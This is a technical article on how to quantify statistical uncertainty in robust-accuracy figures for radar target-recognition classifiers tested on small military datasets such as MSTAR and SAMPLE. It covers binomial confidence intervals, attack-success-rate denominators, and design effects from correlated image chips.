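# Statistical uncertainty in robust accuracy measured on small military test sets

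## What a robust accuracy figure measures and which test sets stand behind it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that assigns a class, such as a type of tank, to an object in sensor imagery. Much of the public research on it uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which images the ground from a moving platform, by day or night and through cloud. Because an opponent has reason to defeat such software, researchers also test it on deliberately altered images and report its robust accuracy, the share of those images that it still classifies correctly. The test sets are mostly small and cover few vehicles at few sites. A robust accuracy of 76% on such a set is an estimate, and the true figure for the vehicles, places and opponents that matter to a user can be far from it.

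### From images to a percentage

The unit of the test is the chip, a small image cut out around one vehicle. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered chips that the model classifies correctly. An adversarial perturbation is a change to the chip that an attacker computes to make the model err, and the perturbation budget limits its size. The most common convention caps the change to any single pixel. A budget of 8/255 lets each pixel move by up to 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255, too little for most people to notice. Radar allows other kinds of budget. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of pixel changes and of attacks that add one, two or three artificial scatterers, the bright points that appear in a radar image where metal reflects strongly.

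The threat model states how far the attacker may change the input, which is the budget, and what the attacker knows, which matters as much. The 2024 paper *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* compares two attackers who cannot see the target model and build a stand-in for it. Using the same method and budget, the attacker whose stand-in was trained on real radar images fooled eleven target models 51.87% of the time on average, while the attacker whose stand-in was trained on simulated images fooled them 24.97% of the time. A robust accuracy figure therefore has no definite meaning unless its threat model is stated.

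Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard attack when the attacker knows the model completely. It starts from the original chip and calculates which direction of change in each pixel raises the model's prediction error. It moves all pixels a small step in those directions, brings any pixel that has exceeded the budget back within it, and repeats. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes only one step.

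After the attack each chip counts as a pass or a failure. Write $z_i = 1$ if the model gives chip $i$ its correct class under attack and $z_i = 0$ if it does not. The robust accuracy on $n$ chips is then the average

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i .$$

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses a stricter definition, under which a chip passes only if the model is right for every perturbation inside the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation for a network of useful size, so testers run an attack and pass the chip if the attack finds no image that fools the model. Finding such an image proves that the chip fails, but a different attack might still succeed on a chip that passed. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the robust accuracy of the tested chips.

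For a worked case, take Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ARMOR*, a study on fitting robust recognition models onto low-power hardware. They used adversarial training, which generates attacked images during training and teaches the model to classify those:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\tilde x} \; L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x), y\big).$$

The inner part searches within the budget for the altered image $\tilde x$ that raises the model's loss $L$ the most, and the outer part adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower that loss. One of their networks correctly classified 2,366 of 2,425 chips without an attack (97.57% clean accuracy) and 1,836 under 20 steps of PGD at 8/255 (75.71%).

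The attack success rate expresses the same result as the share of chips the attack makes the model misclassify, usually counting only those it classified correctly before the attack. If the attack corrected none of the 59 original errors, it caused 530 new errors among the 2,366 chips first classified correctly, a success rate of 22.4%. Counting the original errors, the model misclassifies 24.3% of all chips under attack.

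That difference in denominator can occur within a single table. Brignac and colleagues describe their test set as 500 chips, 50 for each of ten classes. Accuracy on 500 chips is always a multiple of 0.2 points, yet one clean score of their defended model is 85.09%, which fits 468 correct chips out of 550. Their undefended model scores 90.00% on clean chips, or 495 of 550, and its scores under attack fit a denominator of 495. For example, its 57.58% under a weak FGSM attack is 285 of 495. Most likely, they attacked only the chips that the undefended model had classified correctly. Over all 550 chips, the apparent denominator for the defended model, the score would be 51.8%. The defended model's lead is large enough that the ranking doesn't change, but the denominator alone shifts the score by almost six points, which is a good reason to check it before comparing figures across papers.

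### The public test sets

Most of the evidence on military vehicles comes from one dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the defence research agency DARPA released in the late 1990s. Under its standard protocol, researchers train a model on 3,671 radar image chips taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below horizontal) of 17 degrees and test it on 3,203 taken at 15 degrees.

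Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020), in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, list the chips by vehicle serial number. Summing their rows by class gives 274 test chips each for the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the BRDM2 scout car, the D7 bulldozer, the ZIL131 truck and the ZSU-23/4 anti-aircraft gun. The T62 tank has 273, and the BTR60 and BTR70 armoured personnel carriers have 195 and 196. The BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle has 587 and the T72 tank 582, because the collectors imaged three vehicles of each. Every other class has only one vehicle, so all 3,203 chips come from fourteen vehicles.

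Robust accuracy averages over chips, so the extra vehicles also give the BMP2 and the T72, two of the ten classes, 36% of the weight in the score.

Many researchers drop the extra vehicles and use one serial number per class. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) does this, which leaves 2,747 training chips and 2,425 test chips. Wickramasinghe and colleagues use the same chip counts and call them the standard benchmark. The same model can score differently under the two protocols because the BMP2 and the T72 fall to 16% of the test chips in the smaller one. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) instead splits MSTAR at random, with three parts for training and one for testing. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf counted more than 17 versions of the standard test and more than 33 of the harder ones, which change the viewing angle or the vehicle's configuration or hide part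 of the vehicle. Results reported on MSTAR can therefore come from quite different sets of images.

Chips of one vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, as Shaya (2026) points out in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, and a random split puts them in both the training and test sets. Even the standard protocol separates the two sets only a little. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022) note in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* that its training and test chips show the same vehicles in the same configuration at the same positions on the ground, so a model can exploit the background as well as the vehicle.

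The second military set, SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment), pairs each measured chip with a simulated one. It has 806 pairs for training and 539 for testing, or about 54 test pairs for each of ten classes, with one vehicle per class. In *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models*, Camus, Monteux and colleagues (2026) criticise SAMPLE's narrow coverage because the radar saw the vehicles only from directions between 10 and 80 degrees, under a quarter of the full circle. SAMPLE is also not an independent check on MSTAR, because the measured chips for five of its ten classes come from MSTAR.

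ATRNet-STAR, from China's National University of Defense Technology, is much larger than either. It contains 194,324 images of 40 types of vehicle in five kinds of terrain, at four depression angles and in two radar bands (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025, *ATRNet-STAR*). Shaya found that this total counts every image twice, once in each of two coordinate systems, which leaves 97,375 distinct chips. The main test set holds 29,284 of them. The number of separate views is smaller still, because the radar recorded each view in four polarisations (combinations of wave orientation on sending and receiving), with only about 24,400 chips in any one polarisation. The main test set is also a random 30% of the whole, so near-duplicates are again a problem. All 40 types are civilian cars, buses, trucks and special-purpose vehicles, so the set is useful for studying method but is weak evidence about tanks.

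The usual civilian test sets are the two CIFAR sets of small photographs and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. RobustBench ranks models on all three, using 10,000 test images for each CIFAR set and 5,000 for ImageNet.

| Test set | Test images | Classes | Test images per class | Physical objects shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, full protocol | 3,203 | 10 | 195 to 587 | 14 vehicles |
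| MSTAR, one vehicle per class | 2,425 | 10 | 195 to 274 | 10 vehicles |
| SAMPLE | 539 | 10 | about 54 | 10 vehicles |
| ATRNet-STAR, main test | 29,284 | 40 | about 730 | at least 40 vehicles |
| CIFAR-10 | 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | mostly a new object in each image |
| ImageNet in RobustBench | 5,000 | 1,000 | about 5 | mostly a new object in each image |

The full MSTAR test set has a third as many images as CIFAR-10's, which is not a serious disadvantage. The more important gap is in the last column.

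Military test sets are small mostly because the data take so much labour to collect and label. For ATRNet-STAR, eight people spent six months flying a drone-mounted radar over parked vehicles, and fourteen labellers and two inspectors then spent about four months on annotation. Anyone can hire the vehicles used there, but a foreign army's tank may be impossible to obtain, as Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux remark. Liu and colleagues estimate that more than half of SAR recognition studies still rely on MSTAR.

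### The sample and the population

The population of a claim is the full set of cases to which the claim applies. Someone who buys a recognition system wants to know how often it will be right about the vehicles it encounters in service while an opponent tries to fool it. That population includes vehicles nobody has yet imaged, on ground nobody has flown over. According to Camus and colleagues, a vehicle's radar image changes with the direction of view, the radar's frequency and noise, the surface under the vehicle, the position of its turret, and whether a door is open or a fuel tank is missing. The population also includes attackers, who are hard to treat as random cases because an opponent picks the attack that works best against the system in question.

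The MSTAR sample looks very small for this population, since it includes only three T72s and one T62. The same data look ample for a narrower question, such as how well one network resists one attack on these fourteen vehicles, at 15 degrees and on that ground. The test set has 191 to 274 chips of each vehicle, or one for every 1.3 to 1.9 degrees of the circle on average, which is close to a complete count of the views. Whether a test set is small therefore depends on the claim. Shaya similarly writes that a high score on these benchmarks shows that a network separates the classes "under the conditions of that collection".

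Six things can move the measured share away from the true one. Another selection of chips from the same vehicles would give a slightly different score. Chips resemble one another, so 3,203 of them hold less information than 3,203 unrelated images would. A single collection campaign (one measurement effort with a given sensor, site, period and set of vehicles) does not show how much a second would differ. The attack may miss perturbations that a better attack would find. Retraining the same network from another random starting point produces a model with a different score. Anyone who tests several models on the same chips and reports the best one has chosen partly by luck.

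These errors fall into two kinds. Let $R$ be the robust accuracy in the population of the claim. Let $R_s$ be the figure that an endless supply of chips of the same kind would give, with the same vehicles, campaign, attack and trained model. The total error then splits in two:

$$\hat R - R = (\hat R - R_s) + (R_s - R).$$

The first bracket is random error, which is as likely to make the figure too high as too low and shrinks as the number of chips grows. The second bracket is bias, a fixed difference between what the test set-up measures and what the claim is about. Adding more chips of the same kind does not reduce it.

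At the same pixel budget, Brignac and colleagues' undefended model correctly classified 90 of 495 chips (18%) under the one-step FGSM attack and 35 of 495 (7%) under PGD. Testing ten times as many chips would narrow the uncertainty around the 18% but would not bring it closer to 7%, and the 7% is itself only an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy.

Not all of the six sources fall neatly into random error or bias. Resemblance among chips doesn't change the expected score, but it makes the random error larger than the number of chips suggests. A weak attack always biases the figure upwards. Choosing the best of several models also biases it upwards, but less so with more chips, because luck affects the scores less in a larger test. Retraining and new campaigns are harder to classify. If a test uses one trained model and one campaign but the claim reaches beyond them, their peculiarities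 act as a fixed bias. Across twenty models and twenty campaigns, those peculiarities would vary and average out like any other random error. With only one of each, the tester can't see that variation, and a margin of error calculated from the number of chips covers only the first bracket.

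## Confidence intervals for one robust accuracy figure

The standard margin-of-error formula treats the chips as independent draws from an infinite population. Chips of the same vehicle resemble one another, so intervals computed this way are too narrow for a set like MSTAR.

### The standard error of a proportion

Each tested chip scores 1 with probability $R_s$, the model's robust accuracy on that endless supply, and 0 with probability $1-R_s$. The variance of one score, its average squared distance from $R_s$, is

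$$R_s(1-R_s)^2 + (1-R_s)R_s^2 = R_s(1-R_s).$$

Variances of independent scores add, so the number of correct chips among $n$ has variance $nR_s(1-R_s)$. Dividing the count by $n$ divides the variance by $n^2$. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured and the true rate, is the square root of the result:

$$\mathrm{SE}(\hat R) = \sqrt{\frac{R_s(1-R_s)}{n}}.$$

The tester doesn't know $R_s$, so they use the measured $\hat R$ instead. For 30 correct chips out of 50, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4/50} = 0.069$, or 6.9 percentage points.

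Because $n$ is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many chips. The standard error also depends on the rate itself, since $R_s(1-R_s)$ is largest at 50% and falls to zero at 0% and 100%. Robust accuracy is usually closer to 50% than clean accuracy is, so its standard error is larger for the same number of chips. The network that Wickramasinghe and colleagues tested on 2,425 chips scored 97.57% without an attack, with a standard error of 0.31 points, and 75.71% under attack, with a standard error of 0.87 points.

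### How the plain normal interval fails

With many chips, the distribution of $\hat R$ over repeated tests is close to a normal curve, and 95% of a normal curve lies within 1.96 standard deviations of its centre. The textbook interval, also known as the Wald interval, is therefore

$$\hat R \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat R(1-\hat R)}{n}}.$$

For 30 correct out of 50, the 95% Wald interval runs from 46.4% to 73.6%, which is reasonable. The method works poorly when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. For 48 correct out of 50, the interval reaches up to 101.4%. If the model gets all 50 chips right, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, yet a model that fails on 3% of all chips would get 50 out of 50 right more than one time in five.

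A less visible problem is coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate. For a 95% interval, it should be 95%. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated the actual coverage exactly for many combinations of rate and sample size. With 100 cases, the normal interval contains a true rate of 10.6% in 95.2% of tests but a true rate of 10.7% in only 91.1%.

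The jump occurs because 100 cases allow only 101 possible results, and therefore only 101 intervals. The interval for six successes ends at 10.65%, so it includes 10.6% but excludes 10.7%. Six successes occur in about 4% of tests at these rates, so coverage drops by about that much.

The normal interval's coverage does not improve steadily as the test set grows. At a true rate of 50%, Brown and colleagues found coverage of 95.1% with 17 cases and 91.9% with 40. At a true rate of 0.5%, coverage was 94.5% with 591 cases and 79.2% with 592. Textbooks often allow the normal interval when a test should produce at least five (or ten) successes and at least five (or ten) failures. A test with 40 cases and a true rate of 50% should produce 20 of each, but its coverage is still below 95%.

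Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found the same weakness in tests of language models, where each question is also passed or failed. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 200 tests of each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. Even at 100 questions, the 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times and uses their spread to set the interval, also fell short. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), Edwin Wilson's interval covered the true accuracy better than three versions of the bootstrap at all nine sample sizes tried, though the difference was small from about 50 images upward.

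### The Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The normal interval uses a standard error calculated at the measured rate, which is why it collapses when that rate is 0 or 1. Wilson's 1927 method takes each candidate value $R$ for the true rate, calculates the standard error at that value, and keeps the candidate if the measured rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Writing $c = 1.96$ and $k$ for the number of correct chips, the interval contains every $R$ for which

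$$|\hat R - R| \le c\sqrt{\frac{R(1-R)}{n}}.$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $R$, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

$$\frac{k + c^2/2}{n + c^2} \;\pm\; \frac{c}{n+c^2}\sqrt{n\hat R(1-\hat R) + \frac{c^2}{4}}.$$

With 30 correct chips out of 50 and $c^2 = 3.84$, the centre of the interval is $(30 + 1.92)/(50 + 3.84) = 0.593$. The half-width is $1.96 \times \sqrt{12 + 0.96}/53.84 = 0.131$, so the interval runs from 46.2% to 72.4%. A tester who reports 60% robust accuracy from these 50 chips can't tell whether the model fails on more than half of all chips or gets almost three quarters right.

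The Wilson interval is centred slightly closer to 50% than the measured rate, as if the tester had added about two successes and two failures to the data. The Agresti-Coull interval adds these counts and then applies the normal formula. For 32 of 54, both 95% intervals run from 46.0% to 71.3%.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934, uses the binomial distribution directly instead of a normal approximation. Its lower end is the true rate at which $k$ or more correct chips would occur with a probability of 2.5%, and its upper end is the rate at which $k$ or fewer would. In practice software finds both from the quantiles of a beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

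$$\text{lower} = B(0.025;\, k,\, n-k+1), \qquad \text{upper} = B(0.975;\, k+1,\, n-k),$$

where $B(q; a, b)$ is the value below which a share $q$ of the curve with parameters $a$ and $b$ lies. When $k = 0$ the lower end is 0, and when $k = n$ the upper end is 1. The coverage never falls below 95%, and to achieve this the interval is often wider than it needs to be.

The Bayesian approach starts from a prior, a distribution describing the tester's beliefs about the rate before the test. With a uniform prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, the distribution after the test is proportional to $R^k(1-R)^{n-k}$, which is a beta distribution with parameters $k+1$ and $n-k+1$. The 95% interval runs from its 2.5% point to its 97.5% point. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, gives the parameters $k + \tfrac12$ and $n-k+\tfrac12$. Given the prior and the test result, the true rate lies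 inside the Bayesian interval with 95% probability, whereas the 95% of a confidence interval describes how often the procedure produces an interval containing the true rate over many tests.

| Method | 30 of 50 correct | 48 of 50 correct | 50 of 50 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal (Wald) | 46.4% to 73.6% | 90.6% to 101.4% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 46.2% to 72.4% | 86.5% to 98.9% | 92.9% to 100% |
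| Clopper-Pearson | 45.2% to 73.6% | 86.3% to 99.5% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 46.1% to 72.4% | 86.5% to 98.8% | 93.0% to 99.95% |

All the methods except the normal interval agree to within about a percentage point. Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for up to 40 cases and Agresti-Coull for more, since the three nearly coincide in larger samples and Agresti-Coull is the simplest. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025), which covers samples of up to 1,000, also favours adding four artificial observations at the 95% level. Bowyer and colleagues prefer Wilson or the Bayesian interval, and note that the Bayesian method extends more easily to clustered data.

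Brown and colleagues call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative". *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes its extra width as a modest drawback and reports that the Wilson interval's coverage drops as low as 89%, with 11 cases and a true rate of 95%. The choice should depend on who is harmed when the interval misses the true rate. Clopper-Pearson suits an acceptance test in which a buyer must not be wrong more often than the stated 5%, and Wilson is a good default for research results. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both.

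With Wilson's formula, a measured robust accuracy of 60% carries the following uncertainty at the sizes of some familiar test sets.

| Chips | Comparable test set | Half-width, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | one class in a 500-chip test | 13.1 | 46.2% to 72.4% |
| 195 | smallest MSTAR class | 6.8 | 53.0% to 66.6% |
| 274 | typical MSTAR class | 5.8 | 54.1% to 65.6% |
| 500 | ten classes of 50 | 4.3 | 55.6% to 64.2% |
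| 3,203 | full MSTAR test set | 1.7 | 58.3% to 61.7% |
| 10,000 | CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 59.0% to 61.0% |

### Ross's intervals for target recognition

Timothy Ross of the US Air Force Research Laboratory studied this problem in automatic target recognition (ATR) because ATR tests combine small samples with rates close to 0 or 1. His *Confidence intervals for ATR performance metrics* (2001) compared the normal approximation and Clopper-Pearson with a program that searches for the interval containing exactly the desired share of the Bayesian posterior. He found that the conventional methods could miss their intended error rate by up to 50%, so an interval with a nominal 5% chance of excluding the true value might have a 2.5% or 7.5% chance. He estimated that this is equivalent to getting the interval's width wrong by 10 to 15%, or to needing 10 to 15% more samples.

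For 30 correct chips out of 50, the Clopper-Pearson interval is 28.4 points wide and the Bayesian one 26.3, a difference of 8%. Width shrinks with the square root of $n$, so a tester using Clopper-Pearson would need about 58 chips to match the width of the Bayesian interval with 50. Eight extra chips per class are a real expense when each one requires a flight over a vehicle that is hard to obtain.

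*Accurate confidence intervals for binomial proportion and Poisson rate estimation* (Ross, 2003) gives the full method and checks it by simulation. Across 567,900 simulated tests with randomly drawn true rates, its intervals missed the true rate 28,142 times, or 4.96% against an intended 5%. The conventional methods did worse in extreme cases than the 2001 figure suggests. Clopper-Pearson's miss rate could fall below 2%, which is safe but wastes data. The normal interval's miss rate could be several times the intended 5%, which is more dangerous because it gives the tester unwarranted confidence.

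Ross advised using the normal interval only with more than about 600 samples and a measured rate between 20% and 80%. No class in the standard MSTAR test set has that many samples. For 90 correct out of 100, his method gives 83.1% to 94.9%, while the normal interval gives 84.1% to 95.9%. Both are equally wide, but the normal interval is one percentage point too high, which makes the system under test look more accurate than it should.

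The choice among sound intervals matters much less than the errors they all leave out. Ross noted that the calculation assumes a random sample from a representative population, well separated from the training data, and that in practice "we rarely meet any of these conditions, much less all three". He therefore treated his intervals as a lower bound on the total uncertainty. He also argued that they are most useful for small samples, where the random error is large enough to matter compared with the other errors.

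Many researchers reported no interval. Seven years after Ross's first paper, Kerekes (2008) observed in *Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve Confidence Intervals and Regions* that studies of target detection in radar and other imagery nearly always presented detection probabilities as precise values, although these are estimates.

### A defence tested on 500 chips

The tables in the 2026 study by Brignac and colleagues also give bare percentages, and their denominators needed some reconstruction. The study proposes a defence called semantic smoothing, in which a generative model trained on radar images redraws the vehicle in a possibly attacked chip from randomly chosen viewing angles. The classifier labels each redrawn view, and the majority label wins. The idea is that pixel changes tuned to fool the classifier on one image should mostly disappear when the model redraws the vehicle.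 The researchers compared this with randomized smoothing, an established defence that adds random noise to the chip and takes a vote over 100 noisy copies.

The 50 chips of each class were drawn at random from MSTAR. Under PGD with the largest of three pixel budgets, the undefended classifier classified no chips correctly, and neither did randomized smoothing with the lightest noise. Semantic smoothing with ten redrawn views scored 94.18%. Under an attack with three artificial scatterers, the undefended classifier scored 30.51% and the defended one 85.63%.

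The paper gives no confidence intervals, but readers can compute Wilson intervals from the counts that match its percentages, assuming the chips are independent.

| Model and attack | Correct chips | Robust accuracy | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, PGD, medium budget | 35 of 495 | 7.07% | 5.1% to 9.7% |
| Undefended, PGD, largest budget | 0 of 495 | 0.00% | 0% to 0.8% |
| Undefended, three scatterers | 151 of 495 | 30.51% | 26.6% to 34.7% |
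| Ten views, PGD, largest budget | 518 of 550 | 94.18% | 91.9% to 95.8% |
| Ten views, three scatterers | 471 of 550 | 85.63% | 82.5% to 88.3% |

If the researchers tested the defended model on 500 chips, as the paper's text states, the interval around 94.18% widens only to between 91.8% and 95.9%. The gap between the defended and undefended models is far too large to result from chance in which chips the researchers drew. No interval based on the number of chips can show whether the 94% would hold against a better attack, and the researchers leave to future work an attacker who knows about the defence and optimises against it.

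Claims about single vehicle types are much weaker. The paper reports no scores by class, and 50 chips per class would allow only rough estimates. If the defended model got 47 chips of one class right (94%), the Wilson interval would run from 83.8% to 97.9%. For 43 right (86%) it would be 73.8% to 93.0%, and for 15 right (30%) it would be 19.1% to 43.8%. Fifty chips of each vehicle would therefore not be enough to tell whether the defence protects the T72 as well as the ZIL131 truck, unless the difference were very large. Even if each of the ten class intervals has a coverage of exactly 95%, the probability that all ten contain their true rates is only about 60%.

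### The shrinking denominator of the attack success rate

Many papers report the attack success rate instead of robust accuracy, and its interval rests on fewer chips. *SRAW-Attack* and *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of physical attacks on radar recognition, both use the usual denominator, the $n_c$ chips that the model classified correctly before the attack. Let $k$ of them stay correct under attack. If the attack never corrects an original error, then

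$$\text{attack success rate} = \frac{n_c - k}{n_c}, \qquad \hat R = \frac{k}{n} = \frac{n_c}{n}\,(1 - \text{attack success rate}).$$

*Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), a guide to evaluation methods, lists independent cases and a fixed denominator as two conditions for the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals. Robust accuracy has a fixed denominator because the tester chooses $n$, but $n_c$ depends on the model and on the draw of chips. The usual remedy is to treat $n_c$ as fixed once the clean test is over and use it in place of $n$ in the formula.

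Suppose a class has 50 chips, the model gets 40 right without an attack, and 30 of those stay right under attack. The robust accuracy is 60%, with the interval of 46.2% to 72.4% worked out above. The attack success rate is 10 of 40, or 25%, with an interval of 14.2% to 40.2%. Calculating that interval with a sample size of 50 instead of 40 would give 15.1% to 38.5%, which is too narrow.

For a given attack success rate, the interval widens as clean accuracy falls. If the model had classified only 20 of the 50 chips correctly before the attack, and the attack flipped 5 of them, the success rate would again be 25%, but its interval would stretch from 11.2% to 46.9%. A weak model can therefore have the same attack success rate as a good one, even though the rate is based on fewer chips and the model's robust accuracy is much lower (30% instead of 60%).

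The effect appears in real data from Brignac and colleagues' undefended model. Under the weakest FGSM attack, the model classified 285 chips correctly. That is 57.6% of 495 chips, with an interval of 53.2% to 61.9%, or 51.8% of all 550, with an interval of 47.6% to 56.0%. Each interval excludes the other percentage. The two percentages estimate different quantities, so an interval for one does not apply to the other.

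Readers need the clean accuracy to calculate robust accuracy from an attack success rate, and papers do not always report it. *SRAW-Attack* gives a success rate of 48.33% for PGD against an adversarially trained network. It reports the network's clean accuracy before adversarial training, 98.26%, but not after. If clean accuracy stayed at 98.26%, robust accuracy would be about 51%. Adversarial training often lowers clean accuracy, and if it fell to 80%, robust accuracy would be about 41%. Reporting $n$, $n_c$ and $k$ would remove the ambiguity and let readers compute either interval.

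Papers also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, distinguish a changed prediction from a prediction that differs from the true label. If an attack changes the model's prediction from truck to bulldozer, it succeeds under the first definition even if the chip shows a tank and the model was already wrong. They note that the definitions nearly coincide for accurate classifiers. The two definitions can give different success rates on a class where the model gets only 20 of 50 chips right.

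*SAIPAS* calculates the success rate for each class and then averages the rates, so a class with few correctly classified chips counts as much as one with many. Suppose the true rate is 25% in all ten classes, nine classes have 50 correctly classified chips each, and the tenth has 5. The tenth class's rate then has ten times the variance of any other class's rate and contributes more than half of the variance of the average.

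## Correlated images and the effective size of a test set

The intervals in the previous section assume that the chips are independent. But chips of one vehicle seen from neighbouring directions, or successive frames of a video, form a cluster, a group of images that a model gets right or wrong for the same reason. The true margin of error can then be several times the one computed from the number of images.

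### Why neighbouring images pass and fail together

According to Camus and colleagues, the MSTAR radar recorded each vehicle at almost every degree of azimuth, the direction of view around the vehicle, and the training and test sets contain nearly the same azimuths. When the azimuth changes by one degree, mostly the same metal corners reflect towards the radar, the shadow keeps nearly the same shape and the ground is the same, so the network produces nearly the same scores for both chips. Whether an attack with a fixed budget succeeds depends largely on how far the true class's score exceeds the runner-up's before the attack. An attack that causes a misclassification at 40 degrees will therefore usually cause one at 41 as well.

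The ground around a vehicle also causes correlation, because all the vehicle's chips share it. Shaya blanked out the central 96 by 96 pixels of every MSTAR chip, which removed the vehicle and left only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained on these chips still classified 73.3% of the test chips correctly, where guessing would give 10%. If a network recognises the T62 partly by the ground around it, the ground helps it on all the T62 chips at once.

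Video frames are even closer together in viewing angle than MSTAR chips. A drone flying at 10 metres a second and filming at 25 frames a second moves 40 centimetres between consecutive frames. At a distance of 60 metres, that changes the viewing direction by less than half a degree.

Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, measured how strongly the outcome of a physical attack depends on the view. They attached adversarial patches, printed patterns that make a model misread an object, to seven everyday objects such as a stop sign and a laptop, and took about 305 photographs of each from many positions. Within a metre, the patch fooled the classifier in 62.6% of the images taken at less than 15 degrees from straight on, 30.2% of those taken at 15 to 45 degrees, and 0.2% of those taken at steeper angles. A hundred frames from one steep position would therefore almost all have the same result,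 and the tester would learn little more from them than from one.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a cluster are. For two chips of the same cluster, it compares the probability that both pass with the probability expected if they were independent:

$$\rho = \frac{P(\text{both pass}) - R_s^2}{R_s(1-R_s)}.$$

The within-cluster correlation $\rho$ is 0 for independent chips and 1 for chips that always share a result. With a robust accuracy of 60% and a $\rho$ of 0.5, a chip has an 80% probability of passing if a given neighbour in its cluster passed, and a 30% probability if that neighbour failed.

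The effect on the standard error follows from the rule for the variance of a sum. Let $\sigma^2 = R_s(1-R_s)$ be the variance of one result, and let $G$ clusters hold $m$ chips each, so that $n = Gm$. The number of correct chips in one cluster has a variance made up of the $m$ single variances and the covariances of all $m(m-1)$ ordered pairs, each equal to $\rho\sigma^2$:

$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

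If the clusters are independent of one another, their variances add. Dividing the sum by $n^2$ gives the variance of the measured robust accuracy:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{G\,m\sigma^2\,[1+(m-1)\rho]}{n^2} = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,[1+(m-1)\rho].$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Without it, this is the variance from the previous section. Dividing $n$ by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent chips that would be equally precise:

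$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}.$$

Suppose an MSTAR class has 274 chips and a robust accuracy of 60%, chips within the same 10-degree sector have a $\rho$ of 0.5, and different sectors are independent. These values are illustrative, not measured. The circle has 36 sectors with about 7.6 chips each, so the design effect is $1 + 6.6 \times 0.5 = 4.3$ and the effective sample size is 64. With 64 chips, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval from 47.7% to 71.1%, about twice as wide as the interval from 54.1% to 65.6% that it gives with all 274.

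| Assumed $\rho$ within a sector | Design effect | Effective chips out of 274 | Half-width at 60%, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 274 | 5.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.7 | 165 | 7.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.0 | 92 | 10.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.3 | 64 | 12.0 |
| 1 | 7.6 | 36 | 16.0 |

Recording the same sectors more densely barely increases the effective sample size, which approaches $G/\rho$ (72 in this example) as $m$ grows. Ten times as many chips in the same 36 sectors would raise it only from 64 to 71.

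A small correlation can also greatly reduce the effective sample size when a cluster is large. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn about this in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, which gives the same formula under the name Moulton factor. Suppose that the 273 chips of the only T62 in the test set share a correlation of 0.02, because a quirk of that tank makes it slightly easier or harder to recognise than other T62s. The 273 chips would then give as much information about T62s in general as 42 independent chips, and adding more chips of that tank could never raise that number above 50.

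How the chips should be clustered depends on the claim. For a claim about this one T62 on this ground, the 36 sectors cover the whole circle rather than sample it, so correlation between neighbouring chips adds little error. If the claim covers other T62s, whose weak directions may differ, each weak sector is closer to a single observation and the wider interval is more appropriate. Even that interval may be too narrow, since it assumes that the sectors of one vehicle are independent.

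SAMPLE's test set has about 54 chips per class, which cover only seven sectors rather than the full circle. With the same assumed $\rho$ of 0.5, they are equivalent to about 12 independent chips. At a robust accuracy of 60%, the half-width is then 27 percentage points, compared with 13 if the chips were independent.

### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

A tester rarely knows $\rho$ in advance but can calculate a standard error from the results without it. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the method for tests of language models, where several questions often refer to one passage of text. The same method applies to chips grouped by sector or frames grouped by flight pass.

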